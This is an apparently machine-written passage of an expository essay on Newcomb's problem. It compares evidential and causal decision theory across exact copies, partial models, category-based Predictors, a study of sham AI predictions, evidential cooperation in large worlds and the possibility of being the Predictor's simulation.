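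This seems right about a hidden bias, but less obviously right about an exact copy. A deterministic program might choose entirely on the basis of its beliefs, desires and rule, yet while it is still working out the answer, its choice is perfectly correlated with its copy's. The only thing hidden from it is the result of its unfinished calculation. Huttegger could say that the correlation has gone by the time the program finishes, and he follows the philosopher James Joyce in holding that a fully rational decision uses all the available information. But if the program can't act against its result, finishing the calculation also rules out the other act, and EDT no longer has two conditional probabilities to compare. The dispute is then about when to apply EDT, which examining the copy can't settle.

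### Can you predict your own choice while you are making it?

Everything since the self-prediction example has assumed that you can assign probabilities to your own acts while deciding between them. The philosophers Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi denied this. According to the thesis that "deliberation crowds out prediction", you can't rationally treat an act as a live option and assign it a probability at the same time.

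This view has some plausibility. If a friend asks whether you will take one box, and you haven't decided, you would normally answer by making up your mind, not by consulting statistics about people like you. The mathematician and philosopher Frank Ramsey similarly held that a choice you are making now is irrelevant, for you, to anything that has already happened, even though other people can treat it as a sign. If Ramsey was right, Δ is zero in every Newcomb problem while you are choosing. Huttegger expects this only of agents who act with integrity.

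One argument for the Spohn–Levi thesis concerns betting. Suppose someone offers you a ticket, while you are deliberating, that pays $10 if you take one box. You can make sure the ticket pays, so the price you would give for it seems to show what you are willing to do rather than how likely you think you are to do it. If probabilities are just betting odds, you have none for your own acts. But if you have a million dollars at stake, a $10 ticket would hardly influence your choice, so the price you would pay for it could still be a fair measure of what you expect to do.

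The thesis would cause trouble for EDT, because the usual definition of P(S | A) divides by P(A), so if you have no probability for the act, you have no conditional probability either. A follower of EDT could avoid this by treating conditional probabilities as basic. This works well for an exact copy that can't slip, because you know the copy will send the money if you do, and you don't need to know how likely you are to send it. It works less well when slips are possible, because Δ then depends on c, which is very close to a prediction of your own act. If you couldn't have such a credence, you could never become too sure of yourself to one-box, but you also couldn't say whether Δ was 0.96 or 0.001.

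Alan Hájek, in *Deliberation welcomes prediction* (2016), rejects the thesis. He replies to arguments based on agency, on betting and on decision theory itself, and to the charge that probabilities for one's own options would be idle. In EDT, at least, they would not be idle, since c can determine whether you should take one box or both. He also argues that if rational people had gaps in their probabilities every time they deliberated, some of the foundations of Bayesian reasoning would be threatened, including the usual formula for conditional probability.

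Katia Vavova agrees that Hájek has found what is wrong with some of the arguments, but in *Deliberation and Prediction* (2016) she complains that he misses the best argument for the thesis and its most plausible version. One can hold a weaker view than the claim that you have no probabilities for your options. Someone deciding whether to have another drink may know that she usually does, and still think it would be a mistake to treat that belief as a reason for having the drink or as an excuse for not deciding.

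Part of the dispute may be about words. *Ramsey and Joyce on deliberation and prediction* (2018) argues that the thesis holds if you define credence in Ramsey's way, by what a person would do, but fails under a trivial extension of that definition. On this account, Joyce's rejection of the thesis rests on how he uses words such as "intention", "prediction" and "belief". The practical question for EDT remains, because an agent who has read its own source code is in a different position from one who hasn't, whatever we call c.

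*Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) considers a different question: whether an agent who chooses freely, and not at random, could still be impossible for other people to predict, even with full information about her and her situation. A Predictor can easily simulate even a contrary person, who always does the opposite of what she hears she will do, because she is deterministic. The Predictor only has to keep the prediction from her, since no prediction she hears can be correct. She would have trouble only if she tried to predict herself, because she couldn't avoid knowing the prediction.

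## Human choices and partial models

Nobody can yet copy a person exactly, as engineers can copy a program. A model of you might choose differently from you because it leaves out something that influences you, such as a memory, or because the Predictor's measurements were inaccurate and the model has the details of the memory wrong. Your choice might also depend on physical chance, so no amount of information about you would settle it in advance.

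Omissions and measurement errors in the model weaken the correlation even if your brain is deterministic. The model lacks part of what determines your choice, just as the coarse model of the phone-number chooser lacked her number.

Suppose that one-boxing and two-boxing are equally common, and that for 20% of participants the choice depends on a memory the model leaves out. Measurement errors spoil 10% of the other simulations, and physical chance decides 5% of the remaining cases. Assume that in all these cases the model does no better than a coin toss. The model and the person are then linked in 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.95 = 68.4% of cases and independent in the rest, so Δ is 0.684.

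| Change to the example | Δ |
|---|---|
| None | 0.684 |
| The person's brain is deterministic | 0.72 |
| The model includes the missing memories | 0.855 |
| The model includes them and the measurements are perfect | 0.95 |

With these made-up numbers, adding your memories to the model would help the Predictor much more than removing all randomness from your brain.

The figures are for a participant who doesn't know which case she is in. If she notices that a memory is about to determine her choice, and she knows that the model omits memories, her choice gives her no evidence about the model's and her Δ is zero. If she is sure that no memory is influencing her choice, her Δ is 0.855.

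### Memories, pencils and quantum states

Neal gives two examples of influences that a Predictor could easily miss. A memory might surface while you deliberate, or your pencil lead might break in the middle of a calculation. Statistics about other people won't help much in predicting such details, because no earlier participant had a brain quite like yours. Neal concludes that predicting your choice with 99.99% accuracy would require simulating your thoughts in detail.

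Aaronson calls Newcomb's problem "you-complete", borrowing from complexity theory, where a problem is complete for a class if solving it would let you solve every other problem in the class. You could base your choice on anything, such as whether a childhood friend's name has an even number of letters. He suggests that to reliably predict your choice, the Predictor would therefore need a simulation so detailed that it amounted to another copy of you.

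This is plausible for a Predictor who has to be right however you decide. But most people don't decide by counting letters. If one participant in 50 did, and the model were no better than chance for those people, Δ would be 0.98 instead of 1. With the usual prizes, EDT recommends taking one box if Δ is above 0.001, so a Predictor can give followers of EDT a reason to take one box without coming close to copying anybody.

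In a world of classical physics, a Predictor could in principle make such a copy by measuring every molecule as precisely as it liked without disturbing you, and then calculate what you would do. In quantum physics, the wave function evolves deterministically, but the *no-cloning theorem* implies that nobody can duplicate it without disturbing it, so the Predictor can't get a perfect copy to run. Neal adds that a perfect simulation may also be impossible if nothing can perfectly isolate the deliberation room from the outside world.

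The theorem might make no practical difference, because your choice may depend only on fairly coarse features of your brain, which a Predictor could measure accurately enough. Neal says nobody currently knows whether this is true. He guesses that one could in principle create a simulated person very similar to you, but that for some participants the simulated person would have a significant chance of choosing differently. These participants' thoughts may depend sensitively on the details of a memory, or on the exact strength or timing of a reaction.

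If he is right, no single Δ applies to all human beings and their simulations. Δ may be near 1 for somebody who settled on one-boxing years ago and never thinks about it, and much lower for somebody who keeps changing her mind.

The simulation also has to finish before you start deliberating. Neal mentions that if the computer were too slow, the Predictor could slow you down by putting you in a strong gravitational field on the way to the room. He admits that this is "utterly impractical".

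### How consistent a person is with herself

Asking the same people the same question twice can show how much a good simulation could reveal. Suppose half of all answers are "one box", and 80% of people give the same answer both times. The chance that your other answer is "one box" is then 80% if you answer "one box" and 20% if you answer "both boxes". For an independent rerun of you, Δ is therefore 0.6.

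The same 80% means less if one answer is much more popular than the other, because people would then often agree with themselves by luck. Let g be the rate of agreement and m the proportion of one-box answers. A person with disposition p gives two different answers with probability 2p(1 − p), so the average of p(1 − p) is (1 − g)/2. This is the part of the variance that is due to the luck of the draw, and Δ is the fraction left over:

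Δ = 1 − (1 − g) / (2m(1 − m))

| Proportion of one-box answers | Agreement | Δ |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 0.60 |
| 70% | 80% | 0.52 |
| 80% | 80% | 0.375 |
| 85% | 80% | 0.22 |

At about 89%, Δ falls to zero, because people who all had the same disposition and answered at random would agree with themselves 80% of the time. (Statisticians use the same correction, under the name of Cohen's kappa, to measure how well two raters agree.)

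A model can predict people's answers better than their own earlier answers do, because it can pick each person's more likely answer. How much better depends on how inconsistency is spread across people. If 60% of people never waver and 40% answer by tossing a coin, the best possible model is right 80% of the time, the same as people's earlier answers. If everyone wavers slightly, with a disposition of either 0.887 or 0.113, people's earlier answers are still right 80% of the time, but the best model is right 88.7% of the time and has a Δ of 0.77. A model that predicts people better than their earlier answers do therefore doesn't necessarily indicate an error.

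Asking a real person twice is not quite the same as running her twice. She may remember her first answer and repeat it to seem consistent, or she may have slept badly, read an article or changed her mind for good reasons. The first makes agreement between her answers too high, and the others make it too low, as a guide to how well a simulation started from this morning's brain scan would match her. Neal's definition of a Newcomb problem also rules out a second turn, since participants might then choose partly to influence the next prediction.

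### A Predictor who sorts people into categories

A Predictor can work without a simulation. Neal describes one who uses only ordinary biographical facts and crude brain measurements. For example, recording whether someone was born in North America, has taken a philosophy course, is under 180 cm tall and has a brain volume above 1,300 cm³ would sort people into 16 categories. A fact can help predict the choice without influencing it. Being short probably doesn't affect what anyone thinks about Newcomb's problem, but a short person is more likely to be a woman, and being a woman might affect it.

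Let w be the proportion of the population in a category, q the proportion of that category who would take one box, and f the probability with which the Predictor forecasts one-boxing for its members. Adding up over the categories, the Predictor's accuracy is

for one-boxers: Σ f × q × w / Σ q × w

for two-boxers: Σ (1 − f) × (1 − q) × w / Σ (1 − q) × w

In one of Neal's examples, 80 people out of every 100 are in a category where 5% take one box, and the other 20 are in a category where 55% do. That makes 4 + 11 = 15 one-boxers and 76 + 9 = 85 two-boxers. The obvious method is to forecast whatever most people in the category do, which makes the Predictor right about 11 of the 15 one-boxers (73.3%) and 76 of the 85 two-boxers (89.4%).

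The standard problem requires these accuracies to be equal, and the Predictor can make them equal by randomising. It forecasts one-boxing for everyone in the smaller category and for a random 13.9% of the larger one. It then correctly predicts 77% of one-boxers and 77% of two-boxers. Randomising also weakens the correlation, reducing Δ from 0.63 to 0.54, and the Predictor does it only to fit the usual statement of the problem.

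Forecasting the majority choice in each category is sometimes useless. Suppose 10 people in every 100 are in a category where 40% take one box, and everyone else takes both. Most people in both categories take both boxes, so this method forecasts two-boxing for everyone. It is right 96% of the time, but Δ is zero. If the Predictor instead forecasts one-boxing for 94.1% of the small category, it correctly forecasts the choices of 94.1% of one-boxers and 94.1% of two-boxers, so Δ is 0.88. Most of its one-boxing forecasts are wrong and it is slightly less accurate overall, but its forecasts now carry a lot of information.

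To do any of this, the Predictor has to know how people in each category choose. Asking them isn't reliable, because people often act differently when the money is real. Neal's solution, which requires "guile", is for the Predictor to convince a sample of people that they face a real Newcomb problem with a Predictor of accuracy R, perhaps by bribing others to pose as satisfied past participants, and watch what they do. If it finds that it can't achieve accuracy R using the categories, it tries again with new people and a lower R, since people's choices may depend on the accuracy they have heard about. It stops when it can achieve the accuracy it claims, so the claim is true from then on.

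Neal concedes that there might be no such value of R above the 0.5005 that EDT needs. Perhaps the Predictor is only 0.65 accurate for people who hear 0.7, only 0.6 accurate for people who hear 0.65, and so on down to 0.5. He thinks this is unlikely, because people who trust the Predictor less may take both boxes more often but have no obvious reason to become less predictable.

More facts should allow better predictions, but the number of categories grows quickly. Twenty yes-or-no facts give more than a million categories, and the Predictor would have to observe hundreds of millions of people to count the choices in each. A statistical model that relates the facts and the choice only in pairs needs 231 numbers. The Predictor could use it to sort people into a few groups by their estimated probability of one-boxing, and then check each group's true rate on a fresh sample. The final figures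 would then be sound even if the model was rather crude.

There is a little evidence that something like this would work. Neal discusses an experiment that the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky published in 1992. They told 40 people, who had just answered dozens of questions about prisoner's dilemmas, that a program from MIT had used those answers to predict their next choice. The first box held 20 points, and the second held either 250 or none. According to the experimenters, 92% of people who had taken only the second box had found the points there, compared with 17% of those who had taken both. Those figures would make Δ 0.75. Of the 40 participants, 65% took only the second box.

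The program didn't exist, but Shafir and Tversky found afterwards that a simple rule based on the earlier answers would have correctly predicted 70% of the one-boxers and 71% of the two-boxers. That gives a Δ of 0.41, well above the 20/250 = 0.08 needed for EDT to recommend one-boxing. Neal warns that 0.41 is probably too high, because they chose the rule using the same 40 people they tested it on, and only 14 of those people took both boxes.

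### When to regard yourself as typical

A participant's knowledge of the categories determines how far the Predictor's record applies to her. If she knows her category and what the Predictor forecasts for it, she is in the same position as the philosophy student on the game show, and she learns nothing more from her choice. If she has no idea which category she is in, the record applies to her unchanged. Such ignorance is hard to imagine if the categories are based on age or height, but quite plausible if they are based on gene variants.

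In intermediate cases, she knows her category but not how people in it choose. Neal calculates what she should believe when the Predictor has an accuracy of 0.7, there are two categories, and she starts with no opinion about how common one-boxing is in either. If the categories are the same size, knowing her own doesn't help her, and she should think the prediction has a 70% chance of being right whichever way she chooses. The chance falls to 63.1% if her category contains only 20% of the population, and rises to 71.7% if it contains 80%. The Predictor can have a good overall record while doing badly with a small group, because most of its successes come from the larger one.

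She may also have an opinion about how people like her choose. In Neal's most lopsided example, her initial guess is that about 28% of people in the large category take one box, compared with 40% in her small one. After allowing for the Predictor's accuracy, she should think the prediction is right with probability 0.769 if she takes one box and 0.287 if she takes both. The chance that the Predictor forecast one-boxing is therefore 76.9% if she takes one box and 71.3% if she takes both, so Δ is only 0.056. An observer who knew just the record would have put Δ at 0.4. Hers is smaller because she has almost worked out what the Predictor thinks of people like her, so her own choice tells her very little more.

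Private facts have a similar effect. She may have read Nozick's paper or developed a headache while deliberating, without the Predictor knowing. Suppose the two categories are equal in size and she again starts with no opinion about how anyone chooses. If half of all participants share the private fact, she should trust the Predictor as much as before. If only a fifth share it, her probability that the Predictor is right falls to 56.2%, while the probability for someone in the other four fifths is about 73.5%.

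| The participant's situation | P(correct), if one box | P(correct), if both | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't know her category | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0.40 |
| Is in a category with 20% of people | 0.631 | 0.631 | 0.26 |
| Has a private trait that 20% share | 0.562 | 0.562 | 0.12 |
| Is in the 20% category and thinks it leans less towards both boxes | 0.769 | 0.287 | 0.056 |

You should regard yourself as typical when nothing you know distinguishes your category or your private traits from the alternatives. Neal proves this for several kinds of ignorance. For example, it holds even if your trait could be rare, as long as you had no more reason to expect your trait to be rare than to expect the alternative to be rare.

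You know so many things about yourself that some are bound to be unusual, and the same is true of everyone else. You may have grown up with fringe religious beliefs that you think still affect how you reason, or you may come up with what seems a particularly clever argument for taking both boxes and doubt that anyone who knows only your category could have foreseen it. But if everyone focused on their strangest trait and concluded that the Predictor didn't understand people like them, they would on average be wrong, since it is right about 70% of them.

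The Predictor can make such doubts less likely by keeping its categories secret, or by making them so narrow that traits that are rare in general are common within them. Neal accepts that nobody can be sure this would work on real people, but he only needs us to be able to imagine it working easily.

Under EDT, doubts must be very strong to change what a participant should do. With the usual prizes, the threshold for taking one box is a Δ of 0.001, and even a Δ of 0.056 is 56 times that. If the transparent box held $100,000, the threshold would be 0.1. The participant with the unusual trait should then still take one box, but the one who had nearly guessed her forecast should take both.

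### What you expect the Predictor's data to reveal

Neal's participants know things about themselves that the Predictor doesn't. *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox* (Hoang, 2020) considers a Predictor that has the same prior beliefs as the participant and knows everything the participant knows and more. The Predictor uses its larger body of data to calculate a probability ω that the participant will take one box, then fills the opaque box with probability ω.

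Hoang divides the participant into an "epistemic system", which forms her beliefs, and a "decision system", which makes her choices. Her epistemic system can have poor information about her decision system, so a Predictor may know better than she does what she will do. Similarly, a company may hire outside auditors to find out how it makes its own decisions.

Let m again be her own probability that she will take one box. Hoang proves that EDT's comparison favours one-boxing if and only if

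K/M ≤ Var(ω) / (m(1 − m))

The right-hand side is Δ. It has the same form as the variance formula for a shared disposition, with the Predictor's informed estimate in place of the disposition. The difference matters for humans because ω needn't reflect any real randomness in the person. If her brain is deterministic and the Predictor has all the relevant data, ω is always 0 or 1 and Δ is 1. If some of the data are missing, ω will usually be between 0 and 1, and its variance is smaller.

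Suppose you consider yourself equally likely to take one box or both. If you think the Predictor has no extra data, you can be sure that ω is 0.5, so Δ is zero and you should take both boxes. If you expect its data to move ω to either 0.6 or 0.4, Δ is 0.01/0.25 = 0.04, which is 40 times the threshold for taking one box with the usual prizes. An expected move of about 1.6 percentage points in either direction would be enough. With $500,000 in the transparent box, you would have to expect the data to move ω to about 0.85 or 0.15.

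Hoang also proves that giving the Predictor more data never reduces the variance of ω. Any increase equals the amount you expect the extra data to change the Predictor's estimate. If you think it will learn your height and that height is irrelevant, Δ stays the same, however precise the measurement.

The assumption that the Predictor knows everything you know makes the mathematics much easier but is unrealistic. You know things the Predictor doesn't, such as that you have a headache, and it has files you haven't seen. Hoang expects that one-boxing will still look better the more the Predictor knows when each side has data the other lacks, but doesn't prove this. Neal's calculations cover some of these cases and show that the participant's private knowledge can greatly reduce Δ without eliminating it.

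### A Newcomb choice with nothing behind it

Δ depends on what you *believe* about the Predictor, so it can be large even when the Predictor has no predictive ability. Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, tested how people choose in that situation. In four online studies, they offered most of the 1,305 participants two boxes. Box A held $1, and Box B held $3 if an AI system had predicted that the participant would take only Box B, and nothing otherwise. They didn't tell participants how accurate the system was, and it made no real predictions.

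In the first study, 41 of 100 people gave up the sure dollar when they thought an AI had predicted their choice, compared with 26 of 100 when a random picker wheel decided what was in Box B. In the second study, which had 601 participants, about 15% took one box when the contents were random, compared with 45% when they read that an AI had made a prediction and 42% when they had also exchanged messages with a chatbot first. Combining the studies, the researchers estimate that the supposed AI prediction multiplied the odds of one-boxing by 3.39 (95% confidence interval 2.45 to 4.70).

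So some people give up the dollar even when nothing has predicted their choice, through inattention or for other reasons. The effect of the supposed prediction is the difference between the groups, which is 15 percentage points in the first study and 27 to 30 in the second.

There was no real correlation for these people to exploit. Naito and Shirado put the resulting loss of earnings at between 10.7% and 42.9%, and both figures can be reconstructed from the share of people in the AI conditions who took one box, about 42.9%. By giving up $1, each of them would lose a quarter of the $4 available if Box B always held $3, and all of the money available if it was always empty.

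EDT combined with a mistaken belief about the AI doesn't quite explain the one-boxers' choices. With these prizes, EDT recommends one-boxing only if Δ is above 1/3, which means an accuracy above two thirds. After choosing, but before seeing the outcome, participants in the AI conditions of the second study estimated the accuracy at about 62% on average. At 62%, one-boxing is worth $1.86 and two-boxing $2.14, so EDT recommends taking both boxes.

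One-boxers and two-boxers gave similar estimates of the AI's accuracy, so differences in those estimates don't explain who chose what. Naito and Shirado suggest that, to one-box, people must also treat the act they are about to take as the one the AI predicted. Perhaps many one-boxers compared $3 with $1, as if the prediction were bound to be right, and thought about percentages only when asked. One-boxing was more common among people who were more willing to take risks and among those who knew more about AI. Beliefs about free will made no detectable difference.

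A third study described three everyday situations with the same structure, including a job interview. People chose the equivalent of one box in 10.6% of cases with no prediction, 26.7% with a prediction by an AI and 36.6% with a prediction by a human expert, so the effect isn't limited to AI.

In the last study, 201 people made the choice five times and saw the result each time. The system always predicted one-boxing for one group and two-boxing for the other. One-boxing held steady in the first group. In the other group, which kept finding Box B empty, it fell to 30.6% by the final round, still twice the rate with a random device in the second study. Over the five rounds, the system's overall accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2%, although it never changed its predictions.

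An observer who pooled the groups at the end could find a real correlation between predictions and choices. It would have arisen because earlier results influenced later choices, not because anything had modelled the participants. Because of this influence, repeating a choice isn't the same as rerunning it. A participant who had noticed the pattern could also have told what was in Box B before choosing, so her own Δ would have been zero.

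### Strangers who reason alike

Two people's choices may be correlated even if neither has a model of the other, because people tend to think about problems in similar ways. For example, two civilisations might meet once through a wormhole, and never again, and each pick one person to play a prisoner's dilemma. Cooperating gives you a 1% chance of dying, while defecting gives the other player a 2% chance of dying. If you care only about your own survival, you should cooperate under EDT when Δ is above 0.5.

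You and the other player have each been taken away from everyday life to spend a day deciding how to treat a stranger, and similar considerations may occur to you both. It would be surprising if your choices were not correlated at all. But it is very hard to say how strongly they are correlated, and Δ could easily be positive but tiny. If you have watched other people play prisoner's dilemmas, you already know much of what your own choice might have told you about the other player's.

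A small Δ adds little to the ordinary reasons for cooperating. If you value the other player's life at a fraction k of your own, you should cooperate roughly when k + Δ is above 0.5. With a Δ of 0.01, you would still need to care about the stranger almost half as much as you care about yourself.

This changes if similar games are going on all over a very large universe and you care about what happens in them. Your choice is then very weak evidence about each of a huge number of other choices. Suppose there are a million other players, and you should expect 10,000 more of them to cooperate if you cooperate than if you defect. Those 10,000 each take on a 1% risk, which causes 100 deaths, and each spare their opponent a 2% risk, which saves 200 lives. The average Δ is only 0.01, but a smaller Δ would reduce the deaths and the lives saved in the same proportion, so the lives saved would still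 outnumber the deaths. *Evidential cooperation in large worlds* is the idea that correlations like these give you a reason to compromise with the values of distant agents who decide as you do.

In *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, DiGiovanni (2025) doubts that this idea can guide decisions, at least those of human beings or early AI systems. He also sketches a model of decision-making in which agents are plausibly much more correlated with those who share their values than with those who don't.

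The wormhole example shows why that would matter. Suppose a quarter of the players share your values, and you care only about whether those players survive. If the opponents are a random mixture, you care about 50 of the 200 lives saved. If the extra 10,000 cooperators are also a random mixture, you care about 25 of the 100 who die, so cooperating is worthwhile. But if 85% of those cooperators share your values, because people with your values tend to decide as you do, you care about 85 of those who die and should defect. The break-even point is 50%. To know whether to cooperate, you therefore need to know which distant strangers your choice is evidence about, and that is probably even harder to estimate than the average Δ.

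## Not knowing whether you are the simulation

In the cases so far, except Neal's example with three simulations, you know that you are the participant and not the Predictor's simulation. But a simulation that reproduces your thoughts in enough detail will also wonder how many boxes to take, and it won't be able to tell from its thoughts that it is a simulation. So you might be the simulation. If you are, the Predictor hasn't filled the opaque box yet, and will fill it only if you take one box. This possibility gives you a reason to one-box under CDT too.

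Aaronson made this argument in 2005, in *Dude, it's like you read my mind*, and thought it might be new. It let him take the million without believing that the future affects the past. Neal made the same argument in 2006, in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, and has now worked it out in more detail. Earlier writers, including Lewis, described a Predictor who makes a replica of you, and Neal finds it strange that they didn't notice you might be the replica.

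The argument has three main premises:

1. Functionalism about consciousness is true. That is, whether something is conscious depends on how it works and not on what it is made of, so a detailed enough simulation of you has experiences like yours.
2. You consider yourself equally likely to be the real participant or the simulation.
3. Whichever you are, you want the real participant to get the money.

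The simulation must also have no way to tell that it is the simulation. If a sign in its room read "You are the simulation", it could take one box, and the real participant, who saw no sign, could take both and leave with $1,001,000. The Predictor would then be wrong, so an accurate Predictor has to leave out such clues.

Neal accepts that this may break the rules of Newcomb's problem, because participants are supposed to be sure that the Predictor has already filled the box or left it empty. He thinks a Newcomb problem with nearly perfect predictions is impossible under that rule, and he relaxes it to see what would follow.

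### Four possible states

You may be real or simulated, and the other version of you may take one box or both. The real participant's winnings are:

| | You are real; the simulation took one box | You are real; the simulation took both | You are simulated; the real you will take one box | You are simulated; the real you will take both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **You take one box** | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
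| **You take both boxes** | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| **Gain from taking one** | −$1,000 | −$1,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |

Taking both boxes is no longer better in every state, so CDT has to weigh the states by their probabilities. The gain from taking one box depends only on whether you are real, so CDT's comparison is

U(one box) − U(both boxes) = 1/2 × M − 1/2 × K = $499,500

For EDT, let R be the probability that the other version chooses as you do, whichever version you are. Then

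V(one box) = R × M + (1 − R) × (M + K)/2

V(both boxes) = R × K + (1 − R) × (M + K)/2

The last terms cancel, leaving an advantage of R × (M − K), or $999,000 × R. This is positive for any R above zero, so the threshold of 0.5005 no longer applies.

In the ordinary problem, the only reason to one-box is the correlation, which must be strong enough to outweigh the $1,000. Here you also have an even chance of *causing* the Predictor to put the million in the box. Since R = (1 + Δ)/2, the advantage of one-boxing according to EDT is $499,500 × (1 + Δ). The first $499,500 is the expected effect of your own choice, which is all that CDT counts. The remaining $499,500 × Δ comes from the evidence your choice gives about the other version's choice.

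| R | Δ | EDT's advantage for one box | CDT's advantage for one box |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | $999,000 | $499,500 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | $899,100 | $499,500 |
| 0.5 | 0 | $499,500 | $499,500 |
| 0.1 | −0.8 | $99,900 | $499,500 |
| 0 | −1 | $0 | $499,500 |

If the two versions' choices are uncorrelated, EDT and CDT agree. If the other version were certain to do the opposite of what you did, the bad news would cancel the good effect, and EDT would be indifferent. If it were certain to do the same, EDT's figure would be twice CDT's. Neal explains that CDT's figure of $499,500 is the benefit from one version's choice, so if both versions take one box instead of two, the total benefit is 2 × $499,500.

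These figures assume that any errors come from the simulation choosing differently from the real participant. Neal notes that the prediction could be inaccurate even with a highly accurate simulation, if a careless assistant sometimes filled the boxes wrongly. Errors of that kind would change the calculation. Suppose the simulation always matches you, but the assistant fills the boxes the wrong way 30% of the time, so that R is 0.7. A simulation that takes one box now raises the chance of the million by only 40 percentage points. CDT's advantage for one-boxing falls to 1/2 × $400,000 − 1/2 × $1,000 = $199,500, and EDT's is $399,000. Both theories now recommend one-boxing only if R exceeds 0.5005, which is the earlier threshold, now applied to CDT as well.

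### A simulation that cares only about itself

The Predictor will presumably switch the simulation off soon after the simulation chooses. If you wouldn't care about the real participant's money if you were the simulation, your choice matters to you only if you are real. CDT then recommends taking both boxes and EDT recommends taking one, as usual.

Suppose you are 99% sure that both versions will take both boxes. If you are real, the expected value under CDT is $10,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing. If you are simulated, neither is worth anything to you. Averaging the two cases gives $5,000 and $5,500, so the possibility of being simulated halves both values, but two-boxing still has the higher one.

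In a comment under his post, Aaronson says he assumes that even a simulated you wants to maximise the real one's earnings. Neal argues that it would be bizarre not to want this, since the two have nearly identical thoughts and you are never sure which you are. He even doubts that it is coherent to care only about whichever one you are, because who "I" am changes from minute to minute, and a person that selfish would have no reason to care about her own future.

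I don't think this last argument succeeds. A person can care about her own future because it continues her life, and the real participant's future doesn't continue the simulation's life. Decision theories also usually take an agent's desires as given. If CDT recommends one-boxing only when the agent has sympathy for the real participant, it still recommends two-boxing to agents who have none.

But very little sympathy is needed. Suppose a simulated you values a dollar for the real participant at a fraction k of what the real participant does. CDT then recommends one-boxing whenever k × M exceeds K. With the usual prizes of $1,000,000 and $1,000, any k above a thousandth is enough.

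### Predictors with nobody inside

A table of how people with your education choose has no experiences, so you can be sure you aren't the table. The argument therefore doesn't apply to partial models that predict people by category, and CDT still recommends taking both boxes against them. But if Neal is right that only a simulation of your thoughts could predict you almost perfectly, the argument does apply to the Predictors who make one-boxing most tempting.

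Aaronson went further and defined "you" as anything that suffices to predict your future behaviour. A commenter replied that the Predictor only has to foresee which box you pick, which might require modelling only a small part of your brain. Aaronson returned to his argument that the problem is "you-complete", because you could base your choice on anything. Another commenter doubted that people can do this. Aaronson then clarified that the Predictor needs to capture whatever might affect your choice, and so must create another instance of you, at least at the moment of choice.

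This still seems too strong. If you settled on one-boxing years ago and tell everyone so, your friends can predict your choice very reliably, but you needn't wonder whether you are a friend's simulation of you. The commenter who had suggested modelling only part of your brain later imagined Aaronson's solution becoming famous. The Predictor would then only have to check whether you knew and accepted it. Since this wouldn't require a simulation, the argument for one-boxing would no longer apply to the people it had convinced.

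*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) suggests another way to extend the argument. Perhaps you should identify with anything that is certain to act as you do, whether or not it simulates you. This would cover perfect predictions made without simulating you, but you would have to take seriously the possibility that you are something that may have no thoughts at all.

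A detailed simulation might also be what philosophers call a "zombie", a being that behaves like a person but has no experiences. If you are sure that the simulation is a zombie and that you aren't one, you know that you are real. Neal would then treat the prediction like one based on categories, and take both boxes. But an accurate zombie would go through the same steps, "conclude" that it was conscious and therefore real, and take both boxes, so the Predictor would leave the opaque box empty. EDT would still recommend one-boxing, because Δ doesn't depend on whether the simulation has experiences.

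### How likely must it be that you are the simulation?

Let x be your credence that you are the simulation. CDT's advantage for one-boxing is x × M − (1 − x) × K, so CDT recommends one box if

x > K/(M + K) = 1/1001

or just under 0.1%. Below that, it returns to taking both. FQxI's *Outside the Box* describes the proposed solution as always assuming that you are the simulation, which is far more than you need to assume. Somebody who thinks there is only a 1% chance that a simulation would be conscious, and who would otherwise divide her credence evenly, gives herself a 0.5% chance of being simulated. For her, CDT still values one-boxing at $4,005 more than two-boxing. If the transparent box held $100,000, x would have to exceed 1/11, and she should take both.

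Even without doubts about consciousness, the right value of x isn't always obvious. In an example from Cooper and colleagues, the Predictor tosses a coin. If it lands heads, the Predictor fills the box or leaves it empty at random. If it lands tails, the Predictor runs an exact simulation and uses the result to decide whether to fill the box. This Predictor is right 75% of the time.

How likely you are to be simulated is a question with the same structure as the Sleeping Beauty puzzle. Researchers put Beauty to sleep and toss a coin. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and make her forget the first waking before the second. "Halfers" say that when she wakes, she should still think heads has a probability of 1/2. "Thirders" say 1/3, because over many repetitions of the experiment, only a third of her wakings would follow heads.

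In the Predictor's case, a halfer gives tails a probability of 1/2 and splits this equally between being real and being simulated, so x = 1/4. A thirder treats the three possible positions (real after heads, real after tails and simulated after tails) as equally likely, so x = 1/3. With the usual prizes, CDT recommends one-boxing either way. Its expected advantage over two-boxing is $249,250 for the halfer and about $332,667 for the thirder.

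Halfers and thirders can disagree when the transparent box holds a larger prize. Suppose it holds $500,000, and the Predictor runs the simulation 60% of the time and otherwise fills the opaque box at random. The predictions are then right 80% of the time, and Δ is 0.6. A halfer's probability of being the simulation is x = 0.3, so under CDT she should take both boxes, which is worth $50,000 more in expectation. A thirder's is x = 0.6/1.6 = 0.375, so under CDT she should take one box, which is worth $62,500 more.

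The thirder's answer agrees with the ordinary EDT comparison for any prizes. If the Predictor runs the simulation with probability Δ, there are 1 + Δ versions of you on average, and a thirder's x is Δ/(1 + Δ). CDT's advantage for one-boxing is then

(M × Δ − K)/(1 + Δ)

which is EDT's usual M × Δ − K, divided by the average number of versions of you. It is positive in exactly the same cases.

### Twins who each want their own money

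The argument helps CDT in Newcomb's problem because both versions of you want the same person to get the money. The whiteboard twins, however, each want money only for themselves. Even if you don't know which twin you are, sending the million costs you $1,000 and doesn't cause the other twin to send you anything. So CDT still recommends keeping the $1,000.

You might know which twin you are, perhaps from the colour of your hat, or because whoever made the copy gave it different values, so that you want a flourishing civilisation and it wants paperclips. EDT still recommends sending the money, as long as these differences don't break the correlation. CDT can't reach that answer by appealing to uncertainty about which twin you are, because you know.

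The same is true if the Predictor relies on your genes or on what similar people did. So anyone who thinks it is right to one-box or cooperate in these cases should not regard uncertainty about being simulated as a general defence of CDT.

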